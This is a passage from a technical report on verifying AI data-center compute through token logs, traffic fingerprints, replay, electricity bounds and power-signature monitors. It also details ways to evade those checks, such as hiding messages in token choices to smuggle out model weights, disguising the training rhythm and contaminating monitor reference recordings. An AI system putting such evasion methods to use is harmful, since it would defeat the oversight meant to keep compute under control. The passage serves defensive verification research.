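The same day of serving shows how wide a range the other conversions allow. At about four bytes of text per token, the 168 billion output tokens take up 0.7 terabytes. Sent one per message, at the 200 bytes per token assumed earlier, they would take up 34 terabytes. An inspector who knows only that 34 terabytes left the building can't tell whether customers received 168 billion tokens one at a time or 50 times as many in complete answers.

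Input traffic depends on whether cached tokens cross the boundary. A program that uses the service over the internet may resend the whole conversation with every new question, so the cached tokens cross each time. A chat website can keep the conversation on the operator's side and send only the new question. DeepSeek's input would come to about 2.4 terabytes if all the tokens crossed the boundary, or 1.1 terabytes if only the uncached ones did. Cached context can add a lot of traffic but very little computing, so the inspector needs a separate count of it in the log.

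Converting the tokens into energy requires assumptions about the number of nodes, their power draw and the cooling. Suppose the work needed 146 to 222 nodes, each chip and its share of the server drew 700 to 1,300 watts, and cooling and other equipment added 10% to 50%. The day's serving would then have used 22 to 83 megawatt-hours. An inspector could narrow this range considerably by measuring the servers. Those measurements are also the starting point for calculating how much hidden work could be consistent with a power reading.

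Money is the least direct measure. At R1's list prices, the day's tokens would have earned $562,027, although DeepSeek's actual revenue was lower, partly because its website and app were free. Analytics Vidhya lists the prices per million tokens as $0.14 for cached input, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output. Applying these prices to the rounded token counts gives $562,100, which is consistent with DeepSeek's figure. But DeepSeek calculated that figure from its token counts, so it isn't separate evidence that anyone sent the requests.

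A dollar can also buy very different amounts of computing. It buys either about 457,000 output tokens or 7.1 million cached input tokens. The output tokens occupy a node for 31 seconds at DeepSeek's published rate. The cached input tokens would take 97 seconds at the average input rate, but probably take far less. So an inspector can't convert a bank payment into chip-hours without knowing what the customer bought.

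### The residual and the alarm threshold

With so many uncertain conversions, the residual will rarely be zero, even if the data center's operator is honest. The inspector has to decide how large a residual is suspicious. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they check that nobody has removed plutonium or enriched uranium from a plant. They add deliveries to the opening stock, subtract shipments and the closing stock, and call the difference *material unaccounted for*. This difference is rarely zero, because scales and chemical tests are imperfect and some material gets stuck in the pipes.

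For an AI cluster, the corresponding formula is:

Residual = measured chip-hours − chip-hours that the declared work needed

The inspector then needs the residual's standard error, the typical size of the residual that measurement and conversion errors would produce if the operator were honest. The inspector could set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard errors, which gives an honest operator a 5% chance of triggering it if the errors follow a bell curve. Hidden work equal to the threshold would trigger the alarm only half the time, because the errors are as likely to lower the residual as to raise it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the hidden work has to be about 3.3 standard errors.

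Collecting more data reduces random error but not systematic error. Random errors, such as noise in a meter or an unusual mix of prompts, make the residual too high on some days and too low on others, so they partly cancel. Systematic errors, such as a badly calibrated meter or a wrong conversion rate, push the residual in the same direction every day. If the random error is a% of a day's computing and the systematic error is b%, the standard error over n days is √(a²/n + b²)%, which approaches b% as n grows.

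The table assumes a random error of 3% a day and a systematic error of 1.5%. All figures are percentages of the total chip-hours in the period.

| Days combined | Random part | Systematic part | Standard error | Alarm threshold | Hidden work that triggers the alarm with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
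| 90 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 365 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Measuring for more than a month hardly helps. If all the errors were random, the inspector could detect hidden work of about 1% after 90 days, but the systematic error keeps the detection limit at 5%, or 5,000 chips in the imaginary cluster. Assuming a systematic error of only 1.5% is optimistic compared with the DeepSeek example, where the treatment of cached tokens alone changed the answer by 76 nodes, a third of the total.

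The same variation can cause either kind of error, depending on how the inspector measures it. Baker and colleagues report that Meta's throughput changed by 1–2% with the time of day while it was training Llama 3. An inspector who calibrates over whole days will average this out, but one who calibrates only at night will carry the error into every later result.

A cheating operator can also exploit systematic errors in a way it can't exploit random ones. If it knows that the inspector's conversion rate is too generous by 4%, it can hide 4% of its computing every day without affecting the residual. It can also create such an error, for example by running its software inefficiently on calibration day. The inspector should therefore set the rates by running the declared work on a separate reference machine with the fastest software available, and should assume the operator can exploit the largest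 plausible bias.

Systematic errors also change the pattern of false alarms. If all errors were random, an honest operator checked monthly would set off an alarm about once every 20 months. When a systematic error dominates, most honest operators will never set one off, but an unlucky one may do so month after month.

So an alarm is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then focusing checks on the suspicious chips or staff, then allowing more intrusive inspection. In an extreme case, the inspector could demand that the operator switch off the cluster during the investigation. Baker and colleagues compare the focused checks to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which may remeasure a plant's entire stock of nuclear material. AI inspectors can't remeasure chip-hours the way the agency can reweigh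 plutonium, because a chip-hour is gone once it has been used. They can only recheck the records and the conversion rates, which is another reason to secure the records early.

### What a 5% tolerance allows

A 5% residual sounds small, but 5% of 100,000 chips is 5,000 chips. Suppose each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Together they would perform:

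5,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations a day

At that rate, the 5,000 chips would complete a run of 10^25 operations, the size in Scher and Thiergart's example, in about 58 days. A run of 10^26, the reporting threshold in the since-rescinded US order, would take about 19 months. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches about half of peak speed, and at 50% the smaller run would take 46 days. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which 5,000 similar chips would supply in just over three weeks.

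The right tolerance therefore depends on the size of the cluster and the rule that the inspector is enforcing. If 36% of DeepSeek's serving pool were unexplained, that would be about 650 chips, and they would need roughly 15 months to complete a run of 10^25 operations. A very crude account might be good enough for a cluster of that size, but even a far more precise one isn't enough for 100,000 chips. The inspector also has to consider clusters together, because Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training could let several small data centers carry out one large run. An unexplained 5% at each of 20 equal clusters adds up to the computing of one whole cluster.

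The inspector could reduce the tolerated amount by improving the conversion rates or by taking some chips out of the calculation. Scher and Thiergart propose links that are too slow for gradients. Chips behind such links can't take part in a large parallel training run, however efficiently they do their declared work, so the inspector doesn't need to convert their tokens into chip-hours. If 60,000 of the imaginary cluster's chips were behind these links, a 5% tolerance on the other 40,000 would leave 2,000 chips, and the run of 10^25 operations would take about 145 days instead of 58. The operator would lose some flexibility, because a connection that slow may also rule out serving images or video. New training methods that exchange less data could also make the limit ineffective.

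## Checking token logs against captured traffic

The operator writes the token log, so the inspector has to test the log before subtracting anything from it. The test combines the fingerprints, commitments and replays introduced earlier:

1. As data crosses the boundary, the tap fingerprints each group of packets and sends the fingerprint to the inspector, who notes the time. The operator stores the readable originals.
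2. The operator commits to its token log, which also names the model, software and settings behind each answer.
3. The inspector draws a random sample of log entries and another of fingerprints.
4. For each item drawn, the operator delivers the matching prompts and answers to a secure facility, which recomputes the fingerprints from them.
5. The facility runs the prompts through the declared model and compares the results with the recorded answers. The inspector learns only whether they match.

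The inspector needs a sample of log entries to find any that no traffic supports, and a sample of fingerprints to find traffic missing from the log.

A fingerprint rarely covers exactly one answer. Cankaya and colleagues imagine a tap that fingerprints 150 packets at a time, with one token in each packet. If the model writes an answer of 120 tokens and then one of 70, the first fingerprint covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator has to deliver both prompts and both answers for that fingerprint to be reproduced, so it needs an index of what each fingerprint covers. Fingerprinting more packets at a time leaves fewer fingerprints to store but makes each one more work to replay.

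Fingerprinting tokens in larger groups also protects customers' privacy. If each fingerprint covered a single token, the inspector could fingerprint all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and use the results to read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message, or fingerprinting many packets together. They estimate that the originals from a 100,000-chip cluster would fill at most 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives with that capacity would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the cluster.

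### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues call their boundary tap the Secure Gateway Device. Its first stage is an *active warden*, a processor that rewrites packets as they pass and replaces every header field a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers. It uses the jointly generated random numbers described earlier and keeps a translation table so that replies still reach the right computer.

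A buffer then releases the packets on a fixed schedule. In a 10-millisecond window on a 100-gigabit link, the number of packets could still encode about 19 bits, and their order could encode far more. The warden would therefore also fix the order of the connections and the number of packets each sends per window.

The inspector's processor fingerprints the contents and sends the results out on a separate fiber. The results pass through a second timing buffer, owned by the operator, which prevents the inspector's processor from signalling through delays. As with the simpler taps described earlier, optical splitters let each party check the other's components.

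The guards and sensors around the building would have to block every other route out, including radio signals, signals sent over the power lines and changes in heat. The design does not limit messages hidden in incoming prompts.

The system so far consists of a design and a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. The hypothetical cluster at full speed would send about 8,000 times as much. Speed is probably the smaller problem, since other researchers have built wardens for 100-gigabit links. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet assembled the parts into one device. Once they do, they want security specialists to attack it.

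They leave the replay facility to others. In his working paper, Cankaya sketches one on the operator's site, with no outside connection except the agreed result. Several computers from different suppliers would repeat each calculation and compare their answers.

### How many entries to sample

Suppose a fraction f of the log entries is false. One random draw picks a true entry with probability 1 − f, so n separate draws all pick true entries with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

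1 − (1 − f)^n

For 1% false entries and 300 draws, this gives the 95% mentioned earlier. The table gives the sample sizes for other cases.

| False entries | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If the imaginary operator claims that all 100,000 chips are serving and invents 30% of its log entries, a random sample of ten entries has a 97% chance of including at least one fake. Detecting a much smaller fraction of fake entries requires a larger sample, but less computing can be hidden that way. Inventing 0.01% of the work would free only ten chips.

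The formula fails if the operator can predict which entries the inspector will draw and puts its false entries elsewhere. Even if the draws are unpredictable, the operator can defeat a sample by concentrating false entries in two ways. The first is to pack them into a few hours, which can work if the inspector checks only one hour. If the inspector picks an hour at random and checks 300 entries from it, and all the false entries fall in 1% of the hours, the chance of finding any is 1%. It would be 95% if the inspector drew each of the 300 entries separately from the whole log, whether the false entries were packed together or scattered.

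An operator can also put the false tokens in a few very long entries. If 1% of the logged tokens belong to false entries that are 100 times longer than average, only about one entry in 10,000 is false, and 300 draws have a 3% chance of finding one. Drawing tokens instead of entries brings the chance back to 95%, because an entry with 100 times as many logged tokens is then 100 times as likely to be picked.

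The inspector also needs a rule for missing data, because an operator could blame a hardware fault whenever it can't produce an original. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, which would be 48 a day in the imaginary cluster. At full speed, the cluster would produce about 35 billion answers of 500 tokens a day. Even if every failure destroyed 10,000 answers, only about 0.001% of the log would be missing, so an operator that has lost even one of 300 sampled entries has been very unlucky or is hiding something.

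### Why honest replays differ

Running the same request twice can produce different answers, even when the operator is honest. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the serving software picks each token at random according to probabilities the model assigns. The picks depend on a starting number, the *seed*, so a replay with the same seed makes the same picks.

Rounding is harder to control. Chips keep a limited number of digits for each value, so the order in which they add values can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

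A model performs billions of these additions. *EigenAI* (2026) attributes differences between the outputs of identical requests to this rounding, to how the chip schedules calculations, and to changes in how many requests a server processes together. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that different chips can give different outputs from the same model, prompt and seed, largely because of how their specialised arithmetic units add up long sums. Most of these differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

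An inspector who tolerates such differences may also miss some cheating. The operator could serve a *quantized* copy of the model, which stores each parameter with fewer bits and usually needs fewer chip-hours, and use the saved chip-hours for training. It could also encode a hidden message by choosing between tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

### Replay with a tolerance

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether replay can catch the first kind of cheating. It compares each recorded token with the one predicted by a trusted copy of the model using the same seed. Honest answers should differ only occasionally, when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. The method detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, which is less than one typical answer in the imaginary cluster. An AUC above 0.999 means that a random answer from the quantized model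 looks more suspicious than a random answer from the honest model more than 99.9% of the time.

That is a strong result for a known alteration. It doesn't show how many honest operators an inspector would accuse at a particular threshold, or how well the method would work against an operator who makes only as many changes as the threshold permits.

Messages hidden in the tokens are a bigger problem. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from experiments by Rinberg and colleagues that, even with synchronised seeds, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If the 70,000 serving chips in the imaginary cluster each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 14 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than a week. They also estimate that replay reduces the leak by a factor of more than 200, so without replay the model could be smuggled out within an hour.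 Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining leak in their design.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a method that replays an allowed computation, measures how well it predicts each token, and treats whatever it can't predict as possible leakage. A token the replay predicts with certainty can't carry a message, while a choice between two equally likely tokens could carry one bit. This gives the inspector an upper limit on how much information could have been smuggled out, rather than a pass or fail.

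Any method with a tolerance is also more likely to raise a false alarm when the sample is large. If a check wrongly flagged one honest entry in 10,000, a sample of 3,200 would contain at least one false alarm 27% of the time. A mismatch would therefore call for an investigation, as a large residual does. In a working paper, Cankaya recommends testing the system for typical false alarms beforehand and agreeing on a procedure that ends by attributing each mismatch to either error or malice. He also warns that cheaters have little to fear if they can always blame a malfunction.

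### Exact replay and cryptographic proofs

Exact replay would remove most of this ambiguity. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, finds that much of the apparent randomness in common serving software is repeatable. Results vary between setups, but the same setup reproduces them bit for bit. The exception is software that uses atomic operations, because these let parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

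The operator therefore has to record which requests the server processed together, the exact software versions, how the server divided the model among the chips, and the random seeds. The facility doesn't need identical chips, because Cankaya reproduces the results of several types of Nvidia chip in software. The rounding errors then provide evidence about the setup. If an operator adds undeclared work to a batch of customers' requests, the rounding in the declared answers may change.

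This approach requires more record-keeping from the operator, and it still has to work across a commercial service's large, frequently changing systems. DeepSeek's V4 is an encouraging case. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek has released software for the model that gives the same result regardless of what else is in the batch, supposedly with minimal loss of speed.

More precise arithmetic also helps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit bfloat16 reduces the difference between recorded and recomputed values by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. But services use short formats to save time and memory, so the extra precision would require more of both for every request, including those the inspector never samples.

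*FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that all these replays require the model's parameters, the complete readable prompt and the seed. An operator that won't bring its model to a replay facility could instead supply zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data in it. *FlashProve-Next* cites a system whose proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as an eight-chip server needs to read the same text. Proving every request would be impractical, but proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the total reading time. The paper's more serious objection is that such proofs usually cover a simplified version of the model's arithmetic, rather than the original that produces customers' answers.

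*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a way to reduce the work of proving a calculation by proving only randomly selected parts after the operator has sealed the records. Each proof is tied to the real prompt and answer, so the operator can't change the answer later. According to the paper, this link doesn't ensure that the calculations between the prompt and the answer are correct, so an operator could still invent a part that the sample misses.

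### Padding, inflated counts and decoys

Replay exposes random padding if the sample includes any. Old answers are harder to catch as padding, because they pass replay no matter how often the operator resends them. A successful replay shows that an answer follows from a prompt, but not when or on which chips it was computed.

The inspector can have the facility search the originals for duplicates. Cankaya mentions a stronger check, in which the inspector supplies fresh random numbers during serving and the operator must immediately combine them with the model's intermediate results. An operator who only resends old text wouldn't have those results ready.

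When the customer receives the whole answer, the facility can also detect an inflated token count easily, by counting the tokens in the captured answer. For example, the log might list 800 tokens when the answer contains 500. Many models write reasoning that the customer never sees, and those tokens don't cross the boundary. For these models, the operator also has to commit to the hidden text, and the replay has to reproduce it before reaching the answer.

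Cached input is harder to check. The facility can confirm that a prompt contained 10,000 tokens, but not whether the chips processed them all or loaded most of the results from storage. An operator could hide chip-hours spent on training by logging cached tokens as newly processed ones.

Decoy requests pass every test in this procedure because the prompt crossed the tap, the log contains the right number of tokens, and the model produced the answer. Replay cannot establish that a genuine customer wanted the answer, so the inspector needs evidence from outside the cluster.

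### The compartmentalization argument

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking that a cluster's work divides into small, separate jobs, as serving naturally does and frontier training (the training of the most advanced models) does not. In serving, once the parameters and software are fixed, each answer depends only on its own prompt and a limited amount of computing. The inspector could have the operator commit to the parameters and software, then require every output to be reproducible from them within set limits on incoming data and computing.

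A very long prompt of a million tokens takes up roughly two or three megabytes if the computer stores each token as a number. A training run on a trillion tokens needs about a million times as much incoming data. The finished model depends on all of that data, so reproducing it from the committed starting point would mean repeating the entire run.

An operator might try to present each training step as a separate small job. But each step starts from the parameters and running averages that the previous step produced, and these aren't among the committed files. At ten bytes per parameter, they take up ten terabytes for a trillion-parameter model, which is several million times the size of the long prompt and far above any limit meant for ordinary requests.

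The paper argues that a data center couldn't pass its checks while carrying out a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to evade them. That conclusion depends heavily on what the inspector can observe. If the taps are only at the building's boundary, a run could proceed inside without producing any output to check. The operator couldn't openly move the resulting model out, or use it to answer customers, because the answers wouldn't match the committed parameters. But 14 megabits a second of hidden messages would be enough to get the model out, so the argument also requires nearly exact replay.

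If taps are placed between groups of chips, the exchange of gradients would break the traffic limits, at least in conventional training. The newer methods mentioned earlier are harder to detect, and Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that they could make even frontier training possible on scattered hardware. If a group of chips trains for hours between small exchanges, most of its progress stays in its own memory. The inspector would have to clear that memory regularly, and Cankaya's working paper lists memory wiping as an additional defence.

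Reinforcement learning is a harder case because much of the work looks exactly like serving. The model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. An operator could produce the answers in the monitored cluster, where each one would pass as a small separate job, and calculate the new parameters elsewhere. It would then need to load those parameters back into the cluster, so the limits also have to cover model updates. An inspector has to decide how often an honest company may replace its model.

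The limits also have to allow for legitimate services. Video uses far more data than text, and an AI agent may work on one task for days while keeping a growing record of its work. An inspector who raises the limits for such customers gives up part of the millionfold margin, but the margin is so large that what remains may be enough.

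## Checking declared serving against electricity use

Replaying log entries can show that the declared serving took place, but not what the rest of the cluster was doing. The other chips also used electricity, which the inspector's power meters recorded. The inspector can check whether the declared tokens account for the total energy used over a day, and whether power rises and falls from second to second as the declared requests would cause it to.

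Adding up the energy works best against the simplest cover story, in which the operator keeps a true log and says that the other 30,000 chips are idle when they are training a model. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that a server with eight H100 chips drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model, or about 230 and 990 watts per chip. At those rates, the 30,000 chips would draw about 7 megawatts if idle and about 30 if training. If the 70,000 serving chips draw 700 watts each, the whole cluster would draw about 79 megawatts before cooling, compared with 56 if the operator's claim were true, and even a fairly crude meter would detect the difference.

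The operator does better by claiming that all 100,000 chips are serving. If that were true, the cluster would draw 70 megawatts, about 9 less than the meter shows. An error of 90 watts per chip in the inspector's estimate would explain the difference. Such errors are easy to make. Latif and colleagues tested a server that its manufacturer rates at 10.2 kilowatts, and it never drew more than 8.5, even in a stress test.

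The size of a load also doesn't reveal its purpose. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts continuously and blends in with other industrial loads of that size.

### How much hidden work an energy total can conceal

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson and colleagues, calculates the most hidden work that an energy reading could fail to rule out. This is difficult because the energy a chip uses per operation varies. On Nvidia's A100, an operation typically used 13.5 times as much energy in the most energy-intensive number format as in the least. The values being multiplied changed energy use by a further factor of nearly two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. Voltage changes it by a factor of about 1.5, according to the literature. The operator controls the format, values and voltage,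 and a meter outside the chip can't detect them.

Over any period, a chip uses this much energy:

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_hid × C_hid + E₀

C_dec and C_hid are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, and r_dec and r_hid are the average energy used per operation of each kind. E₀ is the overhead, the energy the chip uses regardless of how much it computes. The inspector measures E, takes C_dec from the operator's declaration, and has only ranges for the other quantities.

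An honest operator might have done the declared work at the highest plausible cost, r_high, with the highest plausible overhead. The inspector therefore can't raise an alarm unless the reading exceeds that total. A cheating operator does the declared work at the lowest cost, r_low, and keeps the overhead down. It can then spend the energy it saved on hidden operations, at their own lowest cost, r_min:

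C_hid ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_dec + ΔE₀] ÷ r_min

ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead. The next step is to divide everything by C_max, the number of operations the chip could complete in the period at its peak speed in the declared number format:

β_en(h) = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_min + ΔE₀ ÷ (r_min × C_max)

Here h is C_dec ÷ C_max, the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work needs. β_en is the hidden work that the energy reading allows, measured in machines. A β_en of 1 means as many operations as the whole chip could have done in the declared format.

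Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a format in which the chip is γ times as fast, it can't exceed (1 − h)γ. Both limits apply, so the bound is the smaller one:

β(h) = min[β_en(h), (1 − h)γ]

As declared work increases, the first limit rises because more of the energy use is uncertain, while the second falls because the operator has less time left for hidden work. When h is 1, the machine is fully used and the second limit is zero, so the operator can't run hidden work no matter how much energy is unexplained.

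This guarantee rarely helps an inspector who is checking serving, because h counts operations rather than busy hours. A chip generating answers spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. In the earlier calculation, DeepSeek's chips ran at only about 10% of their peak speed. A chip can therefore serve customers all day with an h of about 0.1, and hidden training could use some of the spare capacity.

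### Measurements on the A100

The bound is at its worst when h is 0.42. In one second, an A100's declared work then consists of 131 trillion operations. In the 16-bit format that Kimpson and colleagues used, each operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so an honest operator might have used anything from 144 to 287 joules. That 143-joule range, plus 41 joules of uncertainty from the overhead, makes 184 joules. Hidden operations that use as little energy as possible take 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 joules is enough for 361 trillion of them, or 1.16 machines. The result can exceed 1 because these operations use an 8-bit format in which the A100 is twice as fast (γ = 2).

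The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that may be unreachable, because one schedule would have to combine the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work. To find out how much of it an operator could use in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared two ten-second runs with the same declared work. The honest run used numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply, while the cheating run used numbers that take little and put the saved energy into hidden operations. In the largest case that still passed the energy test, the hidden operations came to 0.41 machines' worth.

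That figure measures how much arithmetic an operator could hide, not how much training. The hidden operations used 0.54 picojoules each, hardly more than multiplying zeros. Calculations with real text in the same study used at least 2.5 picojoules per operation, so the same energy would have been enough for only about 0.09 machines doing such work.

The inspector can lower the ceiling by getting more information or by narrowing its assumptions about what the operator might do. The conditions in each row of the table also apply to the rows below it.

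| What the inspector adds | Bound, in machines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A check of the declared number format | 1.16 | The meter is trustworthy and the declared work really ran |
| Rerunning the declared work to measure its energy | 0.34 | The inspector knows the chip's clock speed and where it kept its data; the two sides' hardware differs by no more than 0.05 picojoules per operation |
| A restriction on the type of hidden work | 0.071 | The hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the two language-model calculations in the tests |
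| A restriction on the overhead | 0.059 | The chip has its data loaded throughout, so its overhead is never that of a cold, unused chip |

Rerunning the work seems to help the most, but it requires knowing the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing that from outside is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. The allowance of 0.05 picojoules is also an assumption. Three more A100s were within 2–3% of the first, but Kimpson and colleagues didn't test other chip models. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, which they suggest for chips from different manufacturers, the bound would be about 0.54.

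The last two rows rest on assumptions about what the operator is doing, which the inspector does not measure. It is reasonable to assume that hidden work has some use, since a cheater gains nothing from multiplying zeros. But the tests covered only two versions of one layer from a single language model, and other useful work might use less electricity. A milder assumption is that the operator trains in a 16-bit format, as large training runs normally do. That lowers the first bound from 1.16 to 0.66 and the second from 0.34 to 0.23.

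As a rough comparison, 30,000 chips training at 40% of their peak speed do as much work as 12,000 chips at full speed, or 0.12 of the imaginary cluster's capacity. If the A100 results applied to the whole cluster, an inspector could rule out a hidden run of this size with a bound of 0.071 or 0.059, but not with a bound of 1.16 or 0.34.

No one has measured a bound for a whole facility. Kimpson and colleagues call it an open question whether the bounds apply at that scale, because the operator can choose how to spread the declared work over thousands of chips. They also read the energy from a counter on the chip. A meter on the supply cable would include losses and cooling, which would widen the bound. Their tests kept the chip busy with arithmetic, while serving depends more on memory. They found a 4% effect from the location of the data and expect a much larger one for work that depends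 more on memory.

The most important caveat is that this check assumes the declared work really ran. If the operator invents log entries and replay doesn't expose them, the inspector will attribute energy used for training to those entries, and the declared work may appear to explain all the electricity used.

### Finding the rhythm of training

The pattern of power use over time may reveal training even when the energy total looks normal, because thousands of chips compute and pause together about once a second during training. Kimpson and colleagues developed a way to find this rhythm in the power supply of a whole data center.

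Their program divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. It then looks for one strong frequency that persists from piece to piece, allowing it to drift slowly because overheated chips and busy network links change the length of a training step. In their simulations, a simpler program that looks for a fixed frequency found 98% of steady training runs but only 23% of runs with moderate drift. The tracking program found at least 96% even with severe drift, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

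The check needs a modest meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate falls to 33%.

The program found every simulated run even when training made up only 20% of the load. On the figures above, the hidden training in the imaginary cluster would account for about 38% of the power.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step made the program much less effective. The most effective form of this disguise hid 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the program still caught 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, but watching for longer would have exposed hardly any of the rest. With the disguise, a small test model needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. Nobody has measured how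 much more a large model would need.

The program could also flag honest operators. A group of servers that only reads prompts, or one that works through a large batch of stored requests, may develop a regular cycle in its power use. The A100's power controls also produce one. If the rules allow small training runs, the program will flag those too. It can't measure a run's size, so the inspector would have to combine its result with the energy total.

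The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the serving part themselves and haven't compared it with a real service.

### Comparing a chip with its own declared work

Scher and Thiergart's suggested baseline check treats any departure from recordings of the declared work as suspicious, so it doesn't require examples of hidden training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the approach on one H200 chip with a probe clamped around its supply cable. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip processed prompts, generated answers, sat idle or ran training, which was sometimes disguised.

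A program learned from recordings of declared reading, writing and idling, then scored each five-second window of current by how unusual it looked. Kimpson used a second set of declared recordings to set the alarm level so that 5% of those windows would score above it. To keep a single odd window from triggering an alarm, the monitor sounded one only after three out of five consecutive windows, each starting a second after the last, had scored above the level.

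On the test day, the chip switched back and forth between serving and training. Kimpson scored 188 of these training episodes, which lasted from about five seconds to four minutes, and the monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already on at the start of 47 episodes. For the others, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time and wrote answers for less than half an hour. Kimpson calculates that the true rate while the chip is writing answers could be as high as about six false alarms an hour. Even at the rate he observed for an idle chip, 100,000 monitors would produce about 12,000 false alarms an hour, so the inspector would need to combine their results before acting on them.

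The experiment also differed greatly from a commercial service. The test model had 168 million parameters, about 1/4,000 as many as DeepSeek-V3. It ran on a single chip, and no opponent adjusted the disguises after seeing how the monitor worked. Such an opponent might succeed, because the best-hidden training scored only slightly above the alarm level, and a few windows of honest serving scored higher than that training.

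### Recording a trustworthy reference

The monitor depends on its reference, a set of recordings of declared work. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, which produce alarms during honest work, from silent failures, which don't.

When he left idle time out of the reference altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which an inspector would notice immediately. But when he included idle time only in the recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor failed without any sign of trouble. The program had not learned from any idle recordings, so it scored idle windows as very unusual, and those scores raised the alarm level above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during serving or idle time, which is what an inspector would expect to see from a compliant chip.

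That failure could happen by accident, but an operator could also cause a similar one deliberately by training a model while the inspector makes the recordings. When training took up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor no longer detected the best-hidden training run. Training has a similar effect when it appears in the recordings used to teach the program what is normal.

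The inspector could test the monitor by running known training and checking for an alarm. This test exposed the failure caused by the idle recordings, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows. It didn't expose the failure caused by the 5% of training, because ordinary training still looked unusual enough to trigger an alarm. The known training therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as well-disguised training would.

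Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and spread them over several days. A short reference from a single day flagged 29% of honest answer-writing on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. But a witness can't see what software is doing inside a chip. The inspector can trust a reference only after making sure that nothing hidden is running, which is what the monitor is supposed to establish.

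Baker and colleagues propose recording the declared work on the inspector's own chips. This keeps the operator from contaminating the recordings, but the chips have to match the operator's hardware closely enough for the recordings to be useful. A large operator would also need a new recording whenever it introduced a model or changed its serving software, and Kimpson didn't test how the effort would grow.

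### Learning from examples of training

A classifier built from many examples of training needs no recordings from the operator's chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp also measured the current of one H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier told training, serving and other computing apart with 97% accuracy. Updates to the model's parameters were particularly recognisable because they depend on memory and draw less power than the computing around them.

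They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari let attackers and defenders improve in turn over five rounds, which produced 20 families of disguises. After each round, the classifier recognised every disguise it had seen before, but it did worse against new ones, especially when the attacker could study the classifier.

| Study | Measurement | Equipment | Detection of disguised training | Main weakness |
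|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters on the chip, once a second | Nine chip types, up to eight chips together | 43–87% for the hardest unfamiliar disguises | An operator could forge the counters |
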